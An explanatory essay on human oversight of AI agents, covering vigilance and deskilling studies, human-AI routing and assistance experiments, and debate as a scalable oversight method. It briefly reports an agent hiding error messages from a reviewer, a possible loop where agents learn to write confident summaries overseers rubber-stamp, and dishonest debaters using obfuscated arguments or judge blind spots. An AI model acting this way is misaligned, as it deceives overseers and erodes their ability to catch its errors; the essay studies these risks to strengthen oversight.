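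Even when they aren't tired, people also miss more when what they are looking for is rare, because they learn to stop looking sooner when they seldom find anything. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

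As an AI system improves, its human reviewers can catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose the clerk reviews 1,000 of the agent's decisions and misses errors at the rates Wolfe found. If 10% of the decisions are wrong, she catches 84 of the 100 errors and 16 get through. If a better agent is wrong only 1% of the time, she catches 7 of 10 errors and 3 get through. The association is safer with the better agent, but it pays for the same 1,000 reviews to catch 7 errors instead of 84.

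In Bainbridge's irony of automation, operators lose skill through lack of practice over months or years, so rest doesn't restore it. Her 1983 paper argued this without testing it experimentally. Researchers have recently tested part of the argument in medicine, where they can count what doctors find with and without AI.

### Does using AI make experts worse?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centres then used the tool on some days and not on others, which let the researchers see how well the doctors did without it.

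The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. If the tool caused the decline, it reduced the skill of very experienced doctors within months.

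The study can't establish that the tool caused the drop in detection. The researchers compared two periods and had no comparison group of doctors who never had the tool, so the season or some other change at the centres could have contributed. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of skill loss.

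A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using an AI tool, and counted the patients in whom a doctor found a polyp (a growth in the bowel lining) of at least 5 mm.

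| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their later rate was 36.3%, but almost none of the increase remained after the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors who had found polyps least often at the start did 299 of the group's 678 examinations before AI, but only 56 of the 476 after it. Three of the experienced doctors got worse between the first and last periods, and three got better. The margin of error for the experienced group rules out a decline as large as the Polish one, though the two studies counted different things.

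Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that might reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be real but temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the tool, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. A trial that randomly assigned some doctors to keep the tool and others to lose it would separate these explanations, and Yuichi Mori, who co-authored both studies, is well placed to run it.

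These doctors look at the bowel themselves, so they are closer to witnesses than someone who reads an agent's report. If their skill does fade, the same could happen to the housing association's surveyor. An app that circles loose slates in her photographs might help her find more, but she could get worse at noticing the ones it doesn't circle.

### Overseeing agents

Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent produces more plans, commands and explanations than its user can follow, so the user starts approving them out of habit. The user also does less of the underlying work and becomes less able to judge it. The researchers argue that developers and employers are making this worse by leaving oversight to users without designing for the limits of human attention.

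They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success and trains its agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve quickly. This resembles the case of the agent that hid its error messages from a reviewer, except that here the reviewer could find the error by looking.

Some parts of this argument have more evidence than others. Experiments directly support the claims that people over-rely on AI advice and that they become less attentive during a session. The claim about lasting loss of skill rests mainly on work like the Polish study, which the Norwegian trial complicates, and neither involved people supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays, along with personal accounts from a blog and Reddit. They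 present the feedback loop as a possibility, not as something they have observed. The difference between reduced attention and lost skill matters because a short break might restore attention, while a lost skill could take months of practice to recover.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions as it works. Claude Code's users are adapting, but partly in the wrong direction. Anthropic reports that the share of users with rules for skipping permission requests was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

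Mitchell and colleagues think that explanations help reviewers but are not enough, because people rarely study them and may trust a wrong answer more when it comes with one. The pooled experiments support this view. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor the AI's stated confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together.

Mitchell and colleagues list many possible remedies. The table applies some of them to the housing association.

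| Remedy | At the housing association | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to a view first | The clerk prices a repair before she sees the agent's figure | Anchoring |
| Ask less often | The agent pays small routine bills, and the manager reviews the rest in batches | Approval fatigue |
| Plant known errors | Someone slips a false invoice in among the real ones | Undetected loss of attention |
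| Breaks and rotation | Nobody approves payments for a whole afternoon | Fading vigilance |
| Practise without AI | The surveyor inspects some roofs without the app | Loss of skill |
| Separate the roles | A manager with a target for fast payment doesn't approve payments | A reason to approve |

The paper tests none of these, and most come from research on other kinds of automation. Some also conflict with the reasons for using an agent. If the clerk has to price every repair herself, the agent saves her little work, so the association would have to limit that rule to large or unusual bills. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

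Planting errors is the most promising of these remedies because it shows whether the others are working. Anthropic's swapped command was a planted error, and any organisation could run a similar test on its own staff. If the association planted 20 false invoices over a few months and the manager caught 3, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Even at the top of that range, she would be missing most of them. Frequent planting might also keep her alert, since false invoices would no longer be so rare. The method has drawbacks, as Mitchell and colleagues recognise. It is a form of workplace surveillance, employers could use the results to punish people, and reviewers might learn to recognise the planted errors instead of the real ones.

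Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by handing most approvals in Claude Code's auto mode to a classifier. This spares people hundreds of requests they were hardly reading, and Anthropic's experiment gives good reason to think the classifier catches far more of the obvious dangers than people do. But if auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Someone who has approved nothing for hours may then have to rule on the actions that were hardest for the classifier to judge, without having followed the work that led to them.

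That is close to the situation Bainbridge described. A user in this position needs more than a button and a one-line command. If the housing association's agent stopped in the same way, it should give the manager the invoice, the photograph, the reason for the block and the surveyor's phone number, and hold the payment for as long as she needs.

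## Does AI assistance make people better checkers?

An AI system can choose who judges each case, including which cases a human reviewer needs to see. Researchers call this routing. The system can also help the reviewer judge a case by collecting evidence or giving its own verdict, which researchers call assistance. Claude Code's auto mode uses a kind of routing when it hands a blocked action back to the user.

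In a study published in October 2025, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and asked people and an AI checker whether each sentence was accurate. A typical claim might be that certain nutrients act as fertilizers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers had also rated each sentence, and the researchers treated their majority verdict as ground truth.

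The AI checker was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, reason about them and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. The checker's answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable runs with that verdict. If 30 of 40 usable runs returned "accurate", its confidence was 75%.

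The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for research. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. A majority vote of the raters who saw each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, though an appendix gives 84.7%.

Bridgers and colleagues then kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority verdict for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, with about 30 more sentences judged correctly than by the AI alone. They chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences might be smaller.

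### What routing needs

Suppose, with invented figures, that the housing association's agent is confident about 80% of bills and gets 95% of those right. It gets 60% of the rest right, while a clerk would get 75% of them right.

AI alone: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%

With routing: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91%

The gain depends on the confidence the agent reports. A well-calibrated system is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Suppose the agent is overconfident and reports at least 90% for every bill. If the association sends the clerk only bills for which the agent's confidence is below 80%, she sees none of them, and accuracy stays at 88%. The association could fix this by raising the threshold, provided the agent still reports slightly lower confidence for the harder bills.

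No threshold helps if the agent's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy. The agent is then right about 88% of the time on the bills it passes on as well as those it keeps. If the clerk gets 75% of the bills she receives right, the result is

0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 75% = 85.4%

Routing now makes the association less accurate than the agent alone. It improves accuracy only when the clerk is right more often than the agent on the bills she receives, which can happen even if the agent is better on average.

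### Evidence without a verdict

Bridgers and colleagues next tested whether assistance helped people with the difficult sentences. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 and showed each group a different selection of the AI's work. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for three of these groups. The 45% figure is calculated from the others in its row.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
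|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were the most accurate when the AI was right, but they also repeated its mistakes. Showing only quotations helped when the AI was right, did no harm when it was wrong, and was the only kind of assistance that clearly improved overall accuracy. Raters still relied too much on the AI's verdicts when they were also shown its stated confidence, or when they were offered a bonus for accuracy that doubled their hourly pay.

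Quotations may be safer because a rater can use them to reach a different conclusion from the AI's, for example when the AI finds the right web page but misreads it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a related danger from assistance that is usually right. It cites a study in which recruiters with a better AI system read applications less carefully, and did worse, than recruiters whose system was deliberately imperfect.

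With quotations and a majority vote, people got 84.5% of the difficult sentences right, and routing reached 91.3% overall, two points more than with unassisted raters. However, the assisted ratings came later, and some of the raters had already practised the task. When Bridgers and colleagues ran both versions at the same time with more experienced raters, routing reached 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with quotations, so practice may explain most of the two-point gain.

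In that later round, showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. People had become better checkers by then, so following the AI was more likely to make them less accurate. An organisation that tests its AI assistance only once, on new staff, could keep using it after it has started to make their checking worse.

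### Arguing with the model

The sentences in the DeepMind study were mostly about things an ordinary person could look up. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) instead gave people specialist questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers.

Their baseline was open consultancy, in which a model gives its own best answer and argues for it, and a person then decides which answer is right. In many earlier experiments, researchers made the model argue for the wrong answer half the time, so trusting it was no better than tossing a coin. Open consultancy is a harder baseline to beat because someone who always trusts the model is as accurate as the model.

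In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, stating how likely they thought each answer was to be right before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right on three of the four, and told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

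Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but people would have scored 75% by accepting every answer from the model. The group that read both arguments reached 73% and the other group 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading both arguments helped on the questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. A bonus for good questioning made no clear difference.

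Some arithmetic shows why the model was hard to beat. Let *p* be the model's accuracy, *a* the share of its wrong answers that people reject, and *b* the share of its right answers that they reject. With two possible answers,

accuracy = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

This is higher than *p* only if *a*/*b* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). People have to reject wrong answers more than three times as often as right ones if the model is right 75% of the time, and more than 19 times as often if it is right 95% of the time.

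Each participant saw one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants answered it correctly, so *a* was 37.5%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. The ratio of these two rates was about 2.1, so participants had some skill, but not enough to beat the model.

Not all 72 successes came from good checking. In 20 cases, the model itself argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people got it to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

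### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in the first study had no outside sources and spent only about seven minutes on each question. For the second study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's explanation and its answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

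The group with the list got 73% right, and the group without it got 74%. So after each doing roughly 16 hours of research, participants were on average no more accurate than someone who accepted every answer without reading it.

Participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what you already believe. Participants may have treated every true detail in an explanation as support for its conclusion. Similarly, a clerk who confirms the address, date and number of slates on the roofer's invoice could feel surer about the felt, even though none of those details bears on it.

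The list may have failed for simpler reasons. Experts judged that only about 40% of its questions were likely to lead a beginner in a useful direction, and following the others took time away from people's own research. In the first wave of participants, those with the list did slightly worse than those without it. This difference disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers offered $15 for each right answer and made clear that people could spend longer. The study is therefore better evidence against this list than against guided research in general.

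Another ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had AI help, but two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that AI help holds good researchers back, but the result is a reason to test whether it does.

These results seem to contradict a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people who consulted a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people were right less often when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They suspect participants gave their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model's when they didn't. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, and this explanation doesn't account for the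 gains on reading comprehension. But if it is right, the advantage of consulting a model over using the model alone on factual questions will shrink as models learn what people know.

Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple kinds of help on questions with two possible answers, and that some participants may not have tried hard. They knew of no public experiment with human judges and a leading model in which a more elaborate method had beaten open consultancy.

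### Has the human contribution shrunk?

Two studies tested human judges with newer models on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on general knowledge, fact-checking, long texts and detecting deception. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, some of which involved spotting unsafe actions by agents, and compared them with those of versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

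The table uses majority votes for people and Claude Sonnet's results for the AI in Shi's study. The last column compares routing with the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. Shi's figure in that column is an average over 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures.

| Study | AI alone | People alone | Only people right | Change from routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgers and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | Not given | +1.6 points |
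| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | 8.9% | +0.4 points |
| Shi and colleagues | 65.3% | 62.5% | 12.7% | −0.3 points |

The benefit from routing has shrunk to almost nothing across these studies, but they used different tasks. Bridgers and colleagues sampled a chatbot's ordinary answers, while Shi and colleagues included only datasets on which their screening model scored below 70%. To measure a trend, researchers would need to give people the same questions alongside older and newer models. One of Xu and colleagues' datasets hints that such a study might find little room for people to improve on newer models. GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of the short factual questions in that dataset right and people got 81.7%, so Xu and colleagues left it out of the routing tests.

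On harder tasks, people still have knowledge that the models lack. In Shi's study, someone who always knew whether to trust the people or Claude Sonnet would have scored 78.0%. Human and AI errors also overlapped less than the two AI models' errors did, which supports the worry that AI checkers share blind spots. But the 12.7% includes lucky guesses. On a question with two answers, random guessing would be right about half the time when the AI was wrong, and no routing system could predict which guesses to trust.

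Routing failed mainly because the systems couldn't identify the cases where people were right. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Shi and colleagues adjusted the models' stated confidence to match their accuracy more closely, but the adjusted confidence was not necessarily better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Forecasting has a similar problem. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) works out how human and AI errors must be related for a human-AI combination to beat either alone, and finds that current models don't naturally meet this requirement on forecasting benchmarks.

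In these studies, assistance often made people agree with the AI more. In one of Shi's tests, raters saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, in random order and with no indication of how confident the model was in each. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7%. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions the model got wrong when answering alone, and rose by 7.3 points on questions it got right. When the model's top answer was wrong and another answer on the list was right, raters rarely chose the right one. On a lie detection test, they chose it only 11% of the time.

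In another test, Gemini split each task into parts and left people the parts where its confidence was low. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but people again corrected fewer of the model's errors. On a set of cultural questions, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its work. Both kinds of assistance also made people worse at recognising detailed plans for unsafe actions. Accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with one kind and 84.9% with the other.

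Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that assistance caused the changes. The assistants also couldn't search the web, although the models answering alone could on two of the datasets, so better assistance might have done less harm. Xu and colleagues found that splitting a task into parts raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories but didn't improve it on detecting deception, possibly because the parts concerned the topic of a conversation rather than whether someone in it was lying.

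Based on these findings, the safest design is for the housing association's clerk to price the repair herself, then see the agent's evidence, and only then see its verdict. Shi and colleagues recommend testing both the delay and evidence shown without a verdict. They also want researchers to test them on answers that are wrong but confident, since those would never reach a person if only low-confidence answers were sent for review.

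### Answers nobody has written down

These experiments all need an answer key, so they leave out questions whose answers nobody has recorded. In the DeepMind study, a rater could call a sentence "unsupported", which the researchers counted as inaccurate. A careful rater who found nothing online about the sentence "The roofer laid new felt last Tuesday" would call it unsupported, even if it was true. Someone who had been in the loft that day could say whether it was true, but better search results would not help the rater.

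Witnesses may add more to an AI system than these studies suggest. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that a person and an AI together can outperform either alone across a wider range of AI abilities when their information overlaps less. The raters in these studies mostly had the same text as the AI, and sometimes the same web access, whereas a witness such as a surveyor on the roof has information that isn't in the agent's file.

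But the agent's confidence is a poor guide to when to send the surveyor. If one roofer in ten bills for felt he didn't lay and the files all look alike, even a perfectly calibrated agent is 90% confident about every house. If the surveyor visits whenever confidence falls below a threshold, she visits no houses at a threshold of 62% and all of them at 95%. Since the agent is equally confident about every house, its confidence can't identify the ones with torn felt, so the association has to choose houses at random or by how much damage a mistake would do.

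Reviewers and witnesses also need different assistance. The clerk needs to see the invoice, the photograph and the damp readings to compare them. But the agent should record the tenant's account before showing the tenant any of these, because a picture can change what she remembers.

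## Can a debate between AIs settle a fact neither has observed?

The clerk at the housing association checks better when she sees the agent's evidence, but the agent still chooses what to show her. Debate is a method of scalable oversight that adds a second AI system, which gains by pointing out what the first one got wrong or left out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe it as a game for training AI systems:

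1. Two AI systems receive the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

In one example, two AI systems debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it until Alice says the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The judge only has to decide the last disputed point, how long a passport takes, rather than compare Alaska with Bali in full.

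Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, a system trained to win learns to be honest, because its opponent would expose a falsehood. They treat the claim as something to test, since it may hold only for some questions and judges. The debaters also have to be about equally capable, or the stronger one could tell lies the weaker one can't refute.

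"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with an image classifier as the judge. Two debaters could see a handwritten digit, and each argued for a different digit by revealing one pixel at a time. They could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them. The classifier, which saw only the revealed pixels, was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% when the debaters chose the six.

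### Halving a long argument

Suppose a pipe bursts in one of the association's blocks. Alice calculates how much water escaped, in 1,024 steps, and Bob disputes the total. The clerk could not follow the whole calculation, but Irving and colleagues describe a way to avoid that. Alice states the result after step 512, and Bob says which half contains the mistake. Alice then states the result at the middle of that half, and Bob chooses again. The disputed part shrinks like this:

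1,024 → 512 → 256 → 128 → 64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

After ten halvings, Alice and Bob disagree about a single step, and the clerk checks only that one. A calculation of about a million steps would need 20 halvings.

According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a judge has to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits (yes-or-no pieces of information) of a debate about a calculation made up of *s* basic logical operations. That is 13 bits for 1,024 operations and 23 for about a million.

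Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. They call the result an analogy, because human judges aren't algorithms and real systems don't play perfectly. The halving method also fails when the steps involve chance, because a dishonest debater could choose outcomes that are each plausible alone but add up to a total that would almost never occur.

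### "The valve was closed at 14:00"

If the last disputed step is 37 × 24 = 888, the clerk can check it on paper. But suppose it is "the valve was closed at 14:00", and the only evidence is the caretaker, who says that it was. Even honest witnesses make mistakes, and this one is right 80% of the time. Before hearing from him, the clerk thought the valve was equally likely to have been open or closed. Bayes' rule gives

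P(closed | report) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

If the clerk believes such reports, she will be right 80% of the time. The debaters can't improve on this, because they have the same report and would have had it whether or not the caretaker was mistaken. A persuasive debater might make her feel 99% sure, but she would still be right no more than 80% of the time. The ten halvings don't help either, since the total is wrong if this step is wrong. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

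A debate can still bring out evidence that the clerk had overlooked. Bob might point to a log showing that the water pressure fell just after 14:00. If the pressure falls that way in 90% of cases where someone has closed the valve and 30% of cases where nobody has, the log triples the odds that someone closed it, from 4:1 to 12:1, or a probability of about 92%. The new evidence came from a sensor that was recording at the time, and Bob found the log.

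Bob might also ask where the caretaker was standing. Suppose half of such witnesses have a clear view and are right 95% of the time, while the others are right 65% of the time. The clerk should still believe both kinds, so she is right 80% of the time overall, as before, but she now knows which reports need further checking.

When no further evidence exists, the best result a debate can reach is an honest probability, such as 80%. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends that position. If judges give this reward too easily, debaters will plead ignorance about everything.

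### Consulting people as little as possible

The original theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption for the honest debater. It represents human judgement as an oracle, a box that answers questions without showing how. Each query to the oracle represents asking a person, so the aim is to make few queries.

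Their theorem for an oracle that always gives the same answer covers any problem that a machine could solve in *T* steps while consulting the oracle as often as it liked. For every such problem, there is a debate with these properties:

- The honest debater wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.
- The honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps.
- The judge needs on the order of *l* log *T* steps, where *l* is the length of a question to the oracle.
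- The judge consults the oracle a fixed number of times, however large *T* is.

In this debate, Alice writes out every step, Bob names one he claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge can also cross-examine the debaters by questioning separate copies of the same system, which can't coordinate their answers. The method is "doubly efficient" because the work is manageable for both the honest debater and the judge.

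People don't always agree, so a second theorem covers an oracle whose answers vary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob challenges her estimate, the judge puts the question to many raters. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

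In this version, a true claim wins at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40%, so repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes it more reliable. The theorem requires that small changes in the oracle's probabilities change the final answer's probability by at most *K* times as much. The number of consultations grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument. Even with *K* = 1, the paper's protocol needs about 20 million answers to settle one challenge. Proofs like this often use far larger numbers than a practical system would need, but the theorem doesn't show that a few raters would be enough.

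Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the oracle to represent human judgement, search results, observations from cameras and sensors, and the output of other software. This creates a difficulty for witnesses, because it treats their reports the same way as reviewers' judgements. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can consult the oracle, which in practice means predicting its answers from what they have learned. An AI system might predict quite well whether people would call a study flawed, because it has read many such judgements, but it has no comparable basis for predicting whether somebody closed a particular valve last Tuesday.

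Asking again doesn't solve this problem, because the second theorem assumes that every answer is independent, even when the judge repeats a question. A hundred raters can give separate opinions about a study, but the caretaker will probably give the same answer every time. And the caffeine debate tests Alice's prediction of what raters think, so Alice wins by predicting that most raters will overlook a real flaw if most of them do.

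### When the judge makes a mistake

A judge who checks only one step can decide the whole debate wrongly with one mistake. If the judge's mistakes are random, debate is still much more reliable than having the judge read every step. A person who misjudges 1% of steps would have a 99% chance of getting the one disputed step right, but only about a 0.003% chance (0.99¹⁰²⁴) of reading all 1,024 steps without a mistake.

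The result is much worse if the human judge always misjudges the same kinds of step. A correct argument of 1,024 steps would then contain about ten that the judge would wrongly reject. If a dishonest Bob had learned which steps these were, it could challenge any of them and win, so a mistake that people seldom make could decide nearly every long debate. Researchers call this tactic judge hacking. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

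Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on having two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful. Their partial answer, in *How to Avoid Debate*, is to use a single system that proves its result to a judge. Their main method applies to calculations that use human answers and whose result stays the same if a small share of those answers change, so the judge can check a sample of them. In one version, the number of checks is inversely proportional to the share of wrong answers the result can withstand, so a result that withstands 5% needs about twice as many checks as one that withstands 10%.

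Chen and colleagues suggest making more tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This seems sensible for judging a contract or a study. It does little for the burst pipe, where the bill depends on one valve and one caretaker, because asking more people who weren't there adds no information. If a result depends on every answer, no method of this kind can avoid checking them all.

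In training, a wrong verdict can also cause many later mistakes. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues study a system that has to learn the right answers from the outcomes of debates (*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, 2026). They construct problems on which the best learner makes *d* mistakes if every verdict is right, but at least on the order of *d* × *k* if *k* verdicts are wrong. Leaving out constant factors, ten wrong verdicts could turn 20 mistakes into 200. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the number of extra mistakes can stay close to the number of wrong labels. The constructed problems are worst cases, so real training may be much less sensitive to wrong verdicts.

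Lechner and colleagues also think that AI systems' advantage over people is likely to come more from facts the systems have learned and people haven't than from computing power, the usual explanation. If they are right, debates will often end on a fact that the judge can't check, and debate helps least in those cases.

### Arguments that nobody can refute

A dishonest debater can also win without exploiting the judge's mistakes. Nobody knows a fast way to factor the product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long, but quick tests can show that such a number isn't prime. Suppose Alice falsely claims that one is prime. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both systems know that one range does, but neither can tell which. If Bob has to choose a range to dispute, Bob will nearly always choose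 one that Alice is right about.

Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it isn't only a theoretical worry, since similar arguments arose in human debates about physics that OpenAI ran around 2020. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing Bob's job:

1. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into parts.
2. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the parts.
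3. Alice chooses a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debate continues inside that part. Alice earns points for correctly predicting which way Bob's probabilities are wrong, and earns more for larger errors.
5. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

In the example, Bob can state that exactly one of the 100 claims is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. Alice can't identify the false one, so the claim she chooses is probably true, in which case Bob's probability is off by only one percentage point. Alice therefore gains very little from the obfuscated argument.

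Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can hold a dishonest prover to low average winnings without needing vastly more computing power. An honest prover can also succeed, but only if it can answer every question and has a stable argument, meaning one where small errors in the parts cause only small errors in the whole. They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. If 200 of 300 studies favour it, nearly 50 of those could be wrong before the majority disappeared.

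Arguments in which every step must be right are less stable. The honest prover's guaranteed average payoff is

1 / ρ^(d + 1)

where *d* is the number of times the debate divides the claim, and ρ measures how much errors in the parts can grow in the whole. For the 1,024-step calculation, *d* is 10. Each half has to be right, so ρ is 2, and the guarantee is 1/2,048 of a point. A developer might find it hard to train a system on a difference that small. The proof itself also needed a repair. An early version had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors found and fixed by changing the definition of stability.

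An advantage of the protocol is that it can show when the debaters lack a fact they need. If they can't know whether the valve was closed, the prover doesn't meet the conditions for a guaranteed reward. The developer would then see from the prover's low reward in training that its answers shouldn't be trusted, but still wouldn't know whether the valve was closed.

### What happened with human judges

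Early experiments tested debate on reading comprehension. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of argument did not help people answer questions about long stories. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had better results with longer debates, in which people could quote from the story to a judge who hadn't read it. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any debate.

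In the successful experiments, the debaters had read the story and the judge had not. Debaters could choose quotations from the story but not invent them, as with the pixels in the digit game. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges in 2024 and found that when the debaters had no more information than the judge, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer directly. This pattern suggests that debate is good at passing on what the debaters have seen, but it isn't evidence that debate can establish something none of them saw.

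In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 without access to the scientific sources, so they had no quotations they could check and had to rely on the AI systems' arguments.

The newest experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), asked 507 people to judge claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. By design, about half began with a mistaken general belief, for example that such aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between two specific claims and then read arguments from Claude Opus 4.5. In the debates, two copies of the model argued for opposite claims, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The table shows how often people were right before and after reading the arguments.

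| What people did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judged a debate alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Judged a single AI adviser, assigned either claim | 51.3% | 48.8% |
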